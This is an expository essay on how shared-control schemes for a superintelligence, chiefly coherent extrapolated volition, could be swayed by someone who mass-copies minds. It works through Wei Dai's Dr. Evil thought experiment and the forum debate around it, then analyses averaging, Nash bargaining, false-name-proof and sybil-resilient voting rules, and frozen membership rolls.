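# Counting rules for shared control of advanced AI that resist manipulation

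## Shared control of an advanced AI and the problem of manufactured members

Shared control of an advanced AI means that the system acts on the combined wishes of many people, whereas ordinary software follows whoever owns or operates it. Most proposals concern superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such a system could determine much of the future, so people would have strong reasons to fight over whom it serves, and sharing control is one way to remove those reasons. Some proposals have the AI average people's considered wishes, while others combine them through bargaining or voting. All of them need a rule for who counts and for how much. This has been manageable among humans because nobody can produce extra adults at will. But if minds could be copied, anyone who wanted more than an equal share of control could add people who agree with them.

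A *member* is anyone whose wishes count in deciding what the AI does. A member's *weight* is how much those wishes count, with one as the standard amount. A *counting rule* determines who is a member and with what weight, such as "every living human, weight one." A *copy* is a mind that someone makes by duplicating all or nearly all of another mind, and a *lineage* is an original member together with all the copies and descendants that come from them. A *manufactured member* is one whom somebody created to increase someone's influence. A *genuinely new person* is a newcomer with wishes of their own whom nobody created for that purpose, such as a child born because a couple wanted one. The main difficulty is that the two can look the same from outside, so a rule strict enough to keep out manufactured members is liable to keep out genuinely new persons as well.

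This section assumes that copies may be persons with claims of their own. If they certainly had no claims, the AI could ignore them and there would be little to solve. Whether a copy is the same person as its original is a separate dispute. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Shulman and Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, leaves that question open for exact and nearly exact copies.

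### Coherent extrapolated volition

The standard example of shared control is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer and better. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, and in Yudkowsky's sense, Fred wants box B. Most cases require more than supplying one missing fact. The AI would have to model what Fred would want if he also thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had continued growing up in the company of other people.

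"Coherent" means that the AI compares billions of such models and acts only where extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few people strongly object. It leaves matters alone where the wishes differ widely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, while they might never agree on pizza toppings. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure that would first work out what procedure people would prefer instead, and could then rewrite itself or be replaced. Whoever dominates the first count would therefore also write the counting rules that follow.

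The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose extrapolated volitions the AI consults. Yudkowsky's base was "humanity's billions as they exist today", and he left them to decide whether later rounds should include others, such as chimpanzees. The base described on Arbital is also all currently existing humans, including very young children, tribes who have never heard of AI, and cryonics patients (people whose bodies or brains were frozen in the hope of revival) if technology can still bring them back. It excludes other mammals, intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, and the dead.

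The reasons for drawing the line there are mostly practical. If animals should have a say, extrapolated humans would presumably see this and give them one, whereas a mistake that the designers built into the base might be permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want very strange things. The dead cannot withdraw their support from the project, and the living can vote to include them. "People who are still alive" is also a Schelling point, a choice people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. Infants and remote tribes are included because ignoring them would be unkind, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence. Most of these reasons apply to a copied human mind about as well as they apply to an infant.

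Yudkowsky favored equal weight mainly because he thought it was fair and would help keep the peace. Programmers, he wrote, are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that Dennis should own the world. Someone advising the programmer on what to do about Dennis can't answer "give it to me", because the programmer strikes the adviser's own name out of any advice, so the adviser has to propose a general policy. Yudkowsky also considered weighting people by wisdom and kindness, but he strongly disliked the idea because somebody would first have to define wisdom, and programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy.

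A commenter on the Arbital page disputed this, listing other rules that people could just as sincerely call fair: weight by present influence, equal weight for every human who has ever lived, or weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. The same commenter pointed out that equal weight would drastically cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, so it seems a poor way to avoid conflict with them. The commenter suggested instead giving each individual enough influence to have no incentive to defect. Such a rule might also resist copying, since a mind in storage has no cooperation to withhold. But it would weight people by bargaining power, which Shulman and Bostrom say comes perilously close to "might makes right".

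### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

Wei Dai (2010) illustrated the flaw in the equal-weight rule in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a four-paragraph story on the forum LessWrong. The story is set in 2045, when Dr. Evil is losing a race with the Singularity Institute to build the first machine intelligence. The Institute's AI is in final testing and will start carrying out CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and run it as software (an upload), but his uploads run far too slowly to help him catch up.

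Then Dr. Evil sees that he may not need to catch up. CEV gives equal weight to all of humanity, and he reasons that uploads surely count as human. If he uploaded himself and made a trillion copies, everyone else together would have less than 1% of the weight. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical copies of a file can be compressed to take up little more room than one. He isn't sure the AI would count identical copies as separate individuals, so he gives each copy one unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, and the whole trillion just fits. He then waits for the week to pass.

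The unique experiences take up very little storage, and they remove the easiest reason to refuse, which is that a trillion identical files are really one file.

The sum is short. Suppose *n* members have equal weight and one of them makes *k* copies, all of whom count. The membership grows to *n* + *k*, and the copier's lineage holds *k* + 1 of the places, so its share of the total weight is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + *k*).

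With eight billion members at the start, the shares come out as follows.

| Copies made | Copier's lineage | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 11% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 100 billion | 93% | 7% |
| 1 trillion | 99.2% | 0.8% |

Each of the other eight billion people still has weight one, but that weight is now a share of the total about 126 times smaller than before. If every member made the same number of copies, each lineage would again hold 1/*n* of the weight, but the members would have paid for a great deal of storage. A race to make copies harms people who cannot afford to copy themselves or refuse to. The influence that a given share of the weight provides depends on whether the AI averages, bargains or votes.

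### Would it work?

The story drew more than 200 comments, and several people denied that the trick would succeed.

One commenter thought extrapolation itself would solve the problem of Dr. Evil, because he is human, his evil intentions are only his current ones, and a wiser Dr. Evil might even want the AI to reverse the exploit. Another commenter, Baughn, answered that the conservative assumption is that Dr. Evil would still be evil after sufficient reflection, perhaps because of brain damage. Carl Shulman argued that moral philosophy has limited power to change things like the desire for status, even in very intelligent people who take an interest in it, and he saw little empirical support for the idea that thinking faster and knowing more would change them radically. Vladimir Nesov did not expect even the most twisted human to lack sympathy entirely, so he thought a sizable share of the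 future would still go to everyone else. Wei Dai replied that people also have wishes that conflict with sympathy, such as wanting to see their enemies suffer, and that a small enough amount of sympathy will not override them.

Yudkowsky thought that extrapolation would seek out "the light in human nature", but said he was not sure. He also accepted that if 80% of people turned out selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

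This reply has a further problem, which arises even if nobody is evil. If extrapolation led everyone to the same wishes, the weights would make no difference and the AI could consult a single person. Equal weight matters only if some disagreement remains, and copies can tip any such disagreement. A kind man with strong views about how cities should look could tip one by copying himself.

Other commenters expected the copies to oppose one another. Dr. Evil wants to rule, so each copy wants to rule, and, as dclayh observed, a trillion others do not want that copy to rule them. D_Alex concluded that the coherent wishes of the remaining 1% would outweigh a trillion separate little volitions. This argument holds only for goals that philosophers call indexical, whose content refers to whoever holds them ("that *I* should rule"). JoshuaZ pointed out that Dr. Evil might want the world to have *a*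 Dr. Evil as its ruler, or might want to destroy it, and the copies would agree on either. Wedrifid distinguished a man who wants to be the one shaping the universe from a man who wants the universe shaped according to his will. Each copy helps the second man get what he wants. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, make the general point that copying an AI with non-indexical goals produces a population of identically motivated agents. Even a would-be tyrant has many opinions that are not about himself, and his copies would vote as a bloc on those.

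The most interesting reply concerns the word "coherent". Yudkowsky had written that coherence is "not a simple question of a majority vote", and that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. So an anonymous commenter asked whether CEV was a democracy of values at all, given that Dr. Evil's values do not cohere with those of the many humans who reject them. Elithrion answered that the 99% of humans who are Dr. Evil would be more coherent than the 1% who are not. That seems correct, because in Yudkowsky's scheme coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or more settled philosophy. Copies of one determined man would rank high on all these measures, so copying himself gives Dr. Evil unanimity as well as numbers.

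A commenter called blogospheroid placed some hope in the scheme's cautious features. It requires more consensus to steer humanity into one narrow future than to rule one out, and the AI is supposed to stop, and may call a programmer, when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. But a trillion near-identical minds would make the extrapolation look less chaotic, and the low bar for vetoes could let them block whatever the others want. Yudkowsky also had second thoughts about the consensus rules within the same essay. He worried that they would make a poor starting procedure too hard to replace, and considered letting a strong enough win rewrite it entirely, a change that would largely favor Dr. Evil.

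Mitchell Porter went further and argued that the AI would derive its principles from how human decision-making works in general, without examining every person's mind, so it would not need to count people. This would help if the AI learned about human nature from a source that the copies did not dominate. Yudkowsky, by contrast, defined the ideal in terms of a detailed model of each individual mind and allowed the AI to approximate it statistically. If 99% of the population were copies of Dr. Evil, any such statistics would mostly describe him.

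Scott Alexander suggested that the AI could instead deter the copying by precommitting to kill the clones of anyone who had copied himself a trillion times, so that nobody who understood the AI would try. Wei Dai asked by what standard an AI that already gave Dr. Evil 99% of the weight would consider this worthwhile. Alexander agreed that the idea would not work if the copying had already happened. I think this exchange matters more than any other in the thread for the design of counting rules.

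The defence has to be in place before the AI first counts anyone, because any copies counted in the first round will vote on whether copies should count. Yudkowsky could leave chimpanzees to a later round because they have no vote in the first one.

Wei Dai had come to suspect that preference utilitarianism, roughly the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences and count each person equally, is seriously wrong, and he offered the story as evidence. Shulman noted that a similar problem appears in any method that requires counting people. AlexMennen proposed that the builder have the AI follow the builder's own wishes, which already include care for others. This defeats Dr. Evil, but only by giving up the shared control he was attacking. Roko doubted that different people's extrapolated wishes would be so similar, and JoshuaZ said that he would prefer a collective decision even if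 he had the power to impose his own idea of the good.

### Why digital minds make the problem urgent

The general problem requires only digital minds with a claim to count, not the brain scanner Dr. Evil needs, which nobody has. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the number of digital minds could grow extremely fast. Software can easily be copied exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds' economic output covers the cost. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. A human baby takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up, while a copy of a mature mind is mature immediately. Going from one mind to a trillion takes forty doublings, or about nine months at an illustrative rate of one doubling a week.

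Digital minds could gain political control without fraud. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to it, including control over transfer payments and the property rights system, once they formed an enormous supermajority. A commenter on Wei Dai's story had made the related point that cheap hardware could let uploads with unrepresentative values quickly become the majority. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

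Refusing to count digital minds would be hard to defend. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. In their later paper, they add that equal moral status does not require identical treatment in every respect, which leaves room for counting rules.

Companies already run AI models in large numbers. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (September 2026) that in August around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An instance, or one running copy of a model, is not necessarily a person, and Bostrom and Shulman call it "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree. Thirty thousand extra members would also add very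 little to a population of eight billion. But the figure illustrates that the number of instances depends on how much computing power a company chooses to devote to them.

### Other ways to change the count

Copying is the fastest way to gain weight under an equal-weight rule, but people could also shift the count by older means, such as a high birth rate. If a group with 10% of the members doubles in size while the rest stay level, its share rises to about 18%. Under a rule that includes infants, the group gains that share as soon as the children are born. Children are a poor way to gain weight, since they grow up and disagree with their parents, and most of them are new persons by any standard. Still, a commenter on Wei Dai's story asked why Dr. Evil's increase should be less legitimate than the earlier gains of groups that outgrew their neighbours, and Gunnar Zarncke answered that Dr.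 Evil did it intentionally.

The two cases differ in intention, but copies made with no intent to manipulate the count can still distort it. Another commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself into trillions of branches, each testing a different hypothesis, planning to merge or discard them once he has his answer. If the AI starts counting while he is still working on the problem, he takes over the result as thoroughly as Dr. Evil would.

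Another commenter noted that a faction can also increase its share of the total weight by killing opponents. A faction with *f* of the *n* places reaches half the weight by adding *n* − 2*f* copies or by killing *n* − 2*f* opponents, so a group of 10 in a membership of 100 would need 80 copies or 80 killings. A rule that counts only people who are still alive, like the one on Arbital, rewards killings that take place before the count.

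The last method is to design minds with chosen preferences. A rule that looks for near-identical members could miss a trillion designed minds that differ from one another but all favour the same cause. Well-meaning people might also be tempted to use this method. Shulman and Bostrom ask how humans could keep their rights and property once digital minds outnumber them. One approach they consider is to create a supermajority of digital minds, with good lives, whose motives include upholding the arrangement. They note that engineering someone's preferences to secure their consent may be objectionable, and compare it with genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. They also note that a programmer building a mind has to give it some preferences and may have no neutral default.

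## What extra members do to averages, bargains and votes

A better way of combining people's wishes might help without changing the counting rule. To see how much, suppose that in a membership of 1,000 people, a faction of 100 wants one thing and the other 900 want another. The faction then adds 800 copies of its own members, which leaves 900 on each side.

### Averages

Suppose the members disagree about how much of the Earth's land to leave wild. The faction wants 80% and everyone else wants 20%, so the mean is 26%. After the copying, the mean is 50%. Every copy, including the first, moves the mean a little.

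The median is the wish of whoever stands in the middle when the AI lines members up by what they want. It stays at 20% until the faction holds half the places, so it is still 20% with 799 copies but jumps to 80% with 801. The AI could instead take the point halfway between the lowest wish and the highest, which stays at 50% however many copies the faction adds. But that point would also be 50% if only one person in the thousand wanted 80%, and that person could push it to 60% by claiming to want 100%.

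The AI could instead estimate how much each member would gain or lose from each option and choose the one with the highest total. If everyone cares equally, this works like a majority vote. If each member of the faction cares four times as much as each opponent, the faction needs just over 125 copies to win instead of just over 800. Anyone who can design minds from scratch would then gain more by giving them very strong wishes than by making more of them.

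### Bargains

A bargain has an advantage over a total, since nobody has to accept a result worse than what they would have had without an agreement. The standard theory is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Let *dᵢ* be what party *i* gets if the talks fail, and *xᵢ* what the party gets from some possible agreement. As Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, define it, the solution is the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

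(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*xₙ* − *dₙ*).

If any party gains nothing, the product of the parties' gains is zero, so the solution gives everyone something. It also doesn't reward a party for having stronger wishes, because multiplying that party's gains by ten multiplies the product by ten for every possible agreement, and the same agreement still has the highest product.

But it doesn't remove the reward for copies. Suppose *p* identical bargainers each gain *x* from an agreement, while *q* others each gain *y*. The product of all the gains is

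*x*ᵖ × *y*^q,

which is also what the AI would maximise if only two parties were bargaining and it gave them weights of *p* and *q*. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that this connection is general. Nash derived his solution from a short list of axioms, one of which is symmetry: roughly, that parties in the same position get the same result. Kalai showed that the two-person solutions that satisfy all the axioms except symmetry are precisely the ones that arise from replicating the parties in a symmetric bargain. Making copies of one side therefore has the same effect as giving that side more bargaining power.

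If the two sides are dividing something like land or energy, and each side's gain is simply its share, the AI maximises *x*ᵖ(1 − *x*)^q. The maximum lies where *p*/*x* = *q*/(1 − *x*), which gives

*x* = *p* / (*p* + *q*).

So the faction of 100 gets 10% when it faces 900 others, and 50% once it has added 800 copies.

Whether copying is worth doing depends on what the faction wants. If the members consume their shares privately, each original's share falls from 0.1% of the total to about 0.056%, because the faction now divides its half among 900 members. A selfish person would therefore lose by copying himself unless he could take the copies' shares, but someone whose goals are not about himself, like the man with strong views about cities, would not.

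The fallback position offers some protection, since copying affects only the division of the gains. Suppose the 900 would keep 60% of the good and the faction 10% if talks failed, leaving 30% to bargain over. The faction would get 13% before the copying and 25% after it, compared with 10% and 50% if neither side had a fallback. But a superintelligence could produce far more than people own today, so nearly everything would be up for division and the protection would be slight.

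Nash's theory also assumes that parties can compromise by degrees, with a lottery if necessary. Without such compromises, a faction could get its favourite outcome by manufacturing a single mind that gains only from that outcome. Every other outcome would make the product of gains zero, so the AI would have to choose the faction's favourite, provided everyone else gained at least slightly from it. With lotteries, adding the same mind would give that outcome only roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance.

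### One party or many

Kalai's calculation treats each copy as a separate party. The AI could instead treat a whole lineage as one party. Economists have studied the same choice for unions, political parties and countries that negotiate as a group.

A person can do worse by bargaining as a member of a group than by bargaining alone, which John Harsanyi called the joint-bargaining paradox. Suppose three people are dividing a sum of money, and each gets a third when they bargain separately. If two of them merge into one party and the two parties split the money equally, each of the merged pair gets a quarter. Under the solution that Bergantiños and colleagues study, groups dividing a fixed sum get equal shares, and each group's share is split equally among its members. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, repeat Chae and Heidhues's explanation that merging reduces several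 "rights to talk" to one and so benefits the outsiders.

Copying reverses this. If two people share a sum equally and one of them is copied, the sum is split equally three ways and his side's share rises from a half to two thirds.

For ordinary groups the paradox looks like a defect, and it can be repaired. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) describes a procedure in which each group first settles on a proposal, and a random draw then selects one group's proposal for the others to accept or reject. A group's chance in the draw is proportional to its size, so members keep their right to talk when they join. In a three-person example, two people who join forces do slightly worse under an older rule (1.125 each, down from 1.135) but slightly better under this procedure (1.167 each).

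The repair brings back the reward for extra members. Vidal-Puga discusses two people who can produce one unit of value together and nothing apart, and who would naturally split it equally. If a third person who contributes nothing joins the second, his formula cuts the first person's share from a half to a third. Vidal-Puga defends giving such people bargaining power, which seems reasonable for a union that recruits existing workers but would be much harder to defend if the second person could create the third.

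Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, put both views on one scale. They use a consistency axiom and a few other conditions to derive a family of solutions in which a group of *c* people has bargaining power proportional to *c*^α, where α is a constant of at least zero. A group counts as one party whatever its size when α = 0, and as *c* parties when α = 1. Values in between reduce the reward for copying but don't remove it. At α = ½, a lineage with a trillion members, bargaining alongside eight billion single people, would have as much power as a million of those people. That is about 0.01% of the total, compared with over 99% at α = 1.

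A low α is hard to use because people can change or hide their groups. At α = ½, a hundred people have a power of 10 if they register as one group and 100 if they register as strangers. Above α = 1, strangers would gain by posing as one group. Grouping makes no difference only at α = 1, where every copy counts in full. People do choose their groups strategically when they can. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga model members who may stay in a group or leave it, and show that if each in turn does whatever benefits them more, they always settle into a stable arrangement. An AI that treated lineages as single parties would therefore have to find out for itself who belongs to which lineage.

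### Votes

With voting, it is easy to work out how many copies a faction needs. Let *f* be the fraction of the *n* members who belong to it, and *q* the fraction of votes that a proposal needs in order to pass. After the faction adds *k* copies, it has *fn* + *k* votes out of *n* + *k*. Setting (*fn* + *k*) / (*n* + *k*) equal to *q* and solving for *k* gives

*k* = *n*(*q* − *f*) / (1 − *q*).

A higher threshold makes proposals harder to pass but easier to block, because a faction can block anything once it holds more than 1 − *q* of the votes. The figures below show how many extra copies bring the faction of 100 in 1,000 exactly to the required share, so it may need one more copy to break a tie.

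| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Copies needed to pass one | Copies needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 800 | 800 |
| Two thirds | 1,700 | 350 |
| Three quarters | 2,600 | 200 |
| 90% | 8,000 | 0 |
| 99% | 89,000 | 0 |
| Everyone | No number is enough | 0 |

Someone who can duplicate a file can make 89,000 copies almost as easily as 800. Only a unanimity rule stops the faction from winning by adding copies, but it also lets any one of the original thousand members block any decision.

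### False-name-proof voting rules

A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by voting under several identities. Economists study such rules mainly for settings like online polls, where the organisers can't easily verify who is voting. The term "false name" isn't ideal for copies, since a copy may be a real person, but copies who want the same thing affect a count exactly as several ballots from one voter would.

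*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) distinguishes two versions of false-name-proofness. In the weaker version, a voter must not gain by casting extra ballots identical to their own, for example by refreshing a web page and clicking the same option again. In the stronger version, which most of the literature uses, a voter must not gain even if the extra ballots differ from the first. The weaker version is enough for exact copies, but the stronger one is needed when someone has designed minds to vote tactically. Both are usually paired with *participation*, the requirement that nobody should do better by not voting.

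Together, the two requirements are surprisingly restrictive, even with the weaker version. Suppose an election would produce outcome X, but would produce Y if one voter cast a duplicate ballot.

- By false-name-proofness, the voter must like X at least as much as Y, since otherwise the duplicate would pay.
- By participation, the duplicate, considered as a voter in its own right, must like Y at least as much as X, since otherwise it would do better to stay at home.
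- The voter and the duplicate have the same preferences, and these contain no ties, so X and Y must be the same outcome.

The duplicate therefore changes nothing. The same argument applies to each further duplicate and also works in reverse, so the AI can discard repeated ballots one at a time without affecting the result. Only the list of different ballots matters. If 999 people prefer A and one prefers B, the result must be the same as with one voter on each side, and the same as if the numbers were reversed. The rule can't respond to a large majority, because one person could have cast all of the majority's ballots.

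Bonifacio and Fioravanti use this to prove that any such rule must also be *anonymous*, meaning that who cast which ballot makes no difference. They then show that no such rule can be *neutral*, meaning that it treats all the options alike. To see why, suppose there are two options and two voters, one preferring A and the other B. If the options swap names, a neutral rule must swap the winner. But there is still one ballot for each option, so by anonymity the winner must stay the same. No single winner can satisfy both conditions, so the rule must be built to favour one option. The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order without ties, that the number of voters can vary, and that the rule does not use chance.

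The stronger version allows even less. As Bonifacio and Fioravanti report, Bu proved in 2013 that it implies anonymity and *strategy-proofness*, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if at least three outcomes are possible and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules that don't use chance are dictatorships. A dictatorship isn't anonymous, so a strongly false-name-proof rule that allows any ranking and doesn't use chance can have at most two possible outcomes. One such rule is "keep A unless everyone prefers B".

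Allowing chance makes neutral rules possible again, but they leave much of the outcome to luck. In 2008 Vincent Conitzer characterised all the anonymous and neutral rules that satisfy participation and the stronger version when chance is allowed. Each rule has a fixed probability *p* of picking an option at random. Otherwise it picks two options at random and chooses between them. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If anybody disagrees, a fair coin decides.

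With a hundred options, one that every voter ranks first is among the two drawn only 2% of the time, so it wins at most 2% of the time. If one voter out of eight billion ranks it last, its chance of winning falls to 1%, the same as if nobody had voted.

Restricting voters' preferences helps somewhat. Suppose the options are bundles of projects and preferences are *separable*, meaning each voter considers each project good or bad regardless of what else is in the bundle. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a rule under which a project goes ahead if it appears in more than half of the *different* favourite bundles that voters submit. This rule satisfies participation and the weaker version, treats the projects alike, lets any bundle win, and uses only each voter's favourite bundle. They prove that no rule can have all five properties if preferences don't have to be separable. Even a simple preference,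 such as wanting either of two dams on a river but not both, isn't separable.

Even with separable preferences, someone can easily defeat the rule by adding ballots that differ slightly. Suppose 999 members want only a library and one wants only a stadium. There are two different ballots, and neither project appears on more than half of them, so neither is built. The stadium's supporter then adds a ballot for a stadium and a museum. The stadium now appears on two of the three different ballots, and the library and museum on one each, so the town builds only the stadium, which one person in a thousand wanted. Dr. Evil could do this easily, because he had already given each of his copies a different experience.

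Other restrictions give more useful rules. When the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the AI can keep the current rate unless all members want to move it in the same direction. It then moves the rate only as far as the member who wants the smallest change would like. Casting extra ballots never helps anyone under this rule, but one person who is content with the current rate can prevent any change. There is also research on elections where casting a ballot costs something, so extra identities are no longer assumed to be free.

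### Favouring the status quo

All the rules above are meant to make extra ballots useless. A more modest aim is to stop extra ballots from changing anything but let them block some changes. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon took this approach in 2019, and Meir, Shapiro and colleagues extended it in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (2020) to elections where some people don't vote. They call a fake or duplicate voter a *sybil*. *Safety* means that sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the honest voters, and *liveness* means that honest voters can still change it despite the sybils.

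The method adds imaginary votes for the status quo and then takes a majority. Suppose 1,000 people vote, of whom 800 are honest and 200 are sybils, though nobody knows which are which. The AI adds 200 imaginary votes, so a proposal needs more than 600 of the 1,200. If all the sybils support it, it still needs more than 400 honest votes, which is a majority of the honest voters, so the rule is safe. But if all the sybils oppose it, it needs more than 600 of the 800 honest votes, so they can block anything that three quarters or fewer of the honest voters support.

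If everyone votes and a fraction σ of all voters are sybils, the safe rule needs at least σ imaginary votes for every real one. A proposal that the sybils oppose then needs support from a fraction (1 + σ) / (2(1 − σ)) of honest voters, which rises quickly as σ grows.

| Sybils among all voters | Honest support needed to overcome them |
|---|---|
| None | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 61% |
| 20% | More than 75% |
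| 30% | More than 93% |
| One third | Impossible |

Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can do better than this limit of one third. Suppose there are 900 voters, of whom 600 are honest and 300 are sybils. In one election, all the honest voters support a proposal and all the sybils oppose it. In another, the honest voters split evenly, 300 to 300, and all the sybils support the proposal. The count is 600 to 300 in favor both times, so any rule based only on the votes must give the same result. If the proposal passes, the sybils have imposed it in the second election without an honest majority. If it fails, they have blocked a proposal that every honest voter supported in the first.

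When honest people don't vote, the vote can tolerate fewer sybils. If μ is the fraction of the whole population who are honest but don't vote, the condition for both safety and liveness becomes 3σ + 2μ < 1. (The paper gives 20% sybils and 20% absentees as an example that works, but those figures make the left side exactly 1, so they just fail.) If the absentees are a random sample of the honest population, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. An AI that consulted everyone's extrapolated volition would have no absentees, so for shared control the relevant limit on sybils is one third.

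Under that limit, the rule could withstand almost four billion copies if there were eight billion honest members, but not a trillion. The designers would also need to estimate the proportion of sybils to decide how many imaginary votes to add. Meir and colleagues suggest doing this by sampling voters, which already means investigating who the voters are.

The bias towards the status quo harms some people. A faction that likes things as they are could make copies just to block change, and someone dying of a disease the AI could cure might not consider delay safe. It also isn't obvious what the status quo would be once a superintelligence exists.

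### What the ballots leave out

The two elections with 900 voters illustrate a problem that applies well beyond rules that favour the status quo. A rule ought to respond to the numbers if 600 people each came to the same view on their own, but resist them if the 600 are one person and 599 copies he made to outvote his neighbours. The ballots are the same in both cases, so a rule that takes only ballots as input can't do both. Ballots that also recorded how strongly people felt would not help, because the copies could fill those in as well.

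The theorems show that a solution would have to use information beyond members' ballots. An AI that could model every member's mind would have a great deal of such information, so the problem may still be solvable. The AI could use the date on which each member came into existence, or who made them and from whom. Alternatively, someone could be required to pay for each new member's weight, or a quota could limit how many join at once. The AI could also measure how much members' minds differ and give less weight to those that are nearly the same. A date is the simplest to apply, since the AI would only need to know who was already a member when the list closed.

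## Frozen rolls that count only people listed by a fixed date

A frozen roll counts only people alive on a fixed date, which the designers choose. The AI lists all of them and gives each a weight of one. Anyone who comes into existence later gets no weight. The AI can apply this rule without guessing anyone's motives or measuring how similar two minds are.

Making copies after the date gains a person nothing because the copies don't add places to the roll. On a closed roll of *n* members, a copier's share is 1/*n* however many copies he makes. If the roll had closed before Dr. Evil started copying, he would still have had one eight-billionth of the weight after making a trillion files. The freeze works equally well against minds that someone designs from scratch and against the innocent scientist with his trillions of branches. It also works whether the AI averages, bargains or votes, since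 all three methods count members from the roll.

The rule must still specify who holds a listed member's place if he copies himself and then disagrees with the copy, or if the scan used to make the copy destroys the original. It could split the place among the copies, as rules based on lineage shares do.

### Choosing the date

Coherent extrapolated volition arguably has a frozen roll already. In May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed to consult the people who exist "today", and Arbital refers to currently existing humans. If "today" means 2004, Dr. Evil acts about forty years too late to get onto the roll. But *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* takes it to mean the day the AI starts work, which Dr. Evil knows a week in advance. His trick depends on getting onto the roll before it closes, and any future date that the designers announce in advance invites the same attempt.

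Shorter notice helps less than one might expect. At an illustrative rate of one doubling a week, a single copier would have about a thousand copies after ten weeks and more than eight billion after 33. Those figures assume that each copy needs hardware to run on, but Dr. Evil only stored his copies, so a week was enough. The designers could close the roll on the day they announce it, but anyone who expected this would have a reason to start copying early, and public discussion of frozen rolls would be enough to create that expectation.

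A date in the past prevents the race, because nobody can go back and add people to the roll. In the comments on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Blueberry suggested counting only people born before some year, such as 2005. Alexandros suggested the date the idea of CEV first appeared, which would mean 2004. This has some logic, since nobody could have manipulated the count before anyone had proposed it.

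Another commenter objected that any such date locks in the population growth that came before it. A roll from 2000 favours the groups that grew fastest between 1900 and 2000, and moving the date back to 1900 raises the same problem for the century before that. The choice of date makes a large difference. On United Nations estimates, Europe's share of the world's people fell from about 22% in 1950 to about 9% today, while Africa's rose from about 9% to about 19%. A roll from 1950 would give Europeans more than twice the weight of Africans, and a roll from today would do the reverse.

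Gunnar Zarncke extended his point about Dr. Evil's intentions to every change in numbers, arguing that none should count if somebody caused it on purpose, whether by cloning, birth control or murder. Jiro doubted that Zarncke meant this, since Zarncke was not proposing to add a couple of million Carthaginians to make up for the ones Rome killed. Zarncke then narrowed the claim, arguing that Rome did not destroy Carthage to sway CEV and that people eventually forget and forgive the deeds of ancestors. The appeal to forgetting is weak, because forgetting a massacre doesn't make it fair. But the narrower point about intention supports Alexandros's date. Nobody alive in early 2004 owed their existence to a plot against CEV, so a roll from that time excludes such plots without anyone having to investigate motives. It doesn't help a people whom others had nearly wiped out by then.

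Following the regress back to an earlier date also means that more of the listed people are dead and more living people are missing from the roll. A roll from 1900 would have no living members, so it could work only by passing places down to descendants.

The roll is mainly meant to stop copying, and nobody can yet copy a human mind. A roll that closed today would therefore keep out human copies as well as one that closed in 2004, and it would leave out far fewer people. The latest safe date is the last day before copying becomes possible, but the designers might learn of that day only afterwards, especially if the first person to succeed keeps it secret. If they move the date forward every year to include newborns, they take that risk every year. If some AI systems turn out to have claims of their own, a roll that closed before such systems could be copied would leave out all of them, since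 AI software has always been easy to copy.

### How many people the roll leaves out

The United Nations estimates that about 130 million people are born each year. The figures below assume that this rate continues. The last column also allows for deaths in childhood and for projected population growth.

| Years since the roll closed | Births since then | Share of living people not on the roll |
|---|---|---|
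| 1 | 130 million | Under 2% |
| 10 | 1.3 billion | About 14% |
| 18 | 2.3 billion | About 24% |

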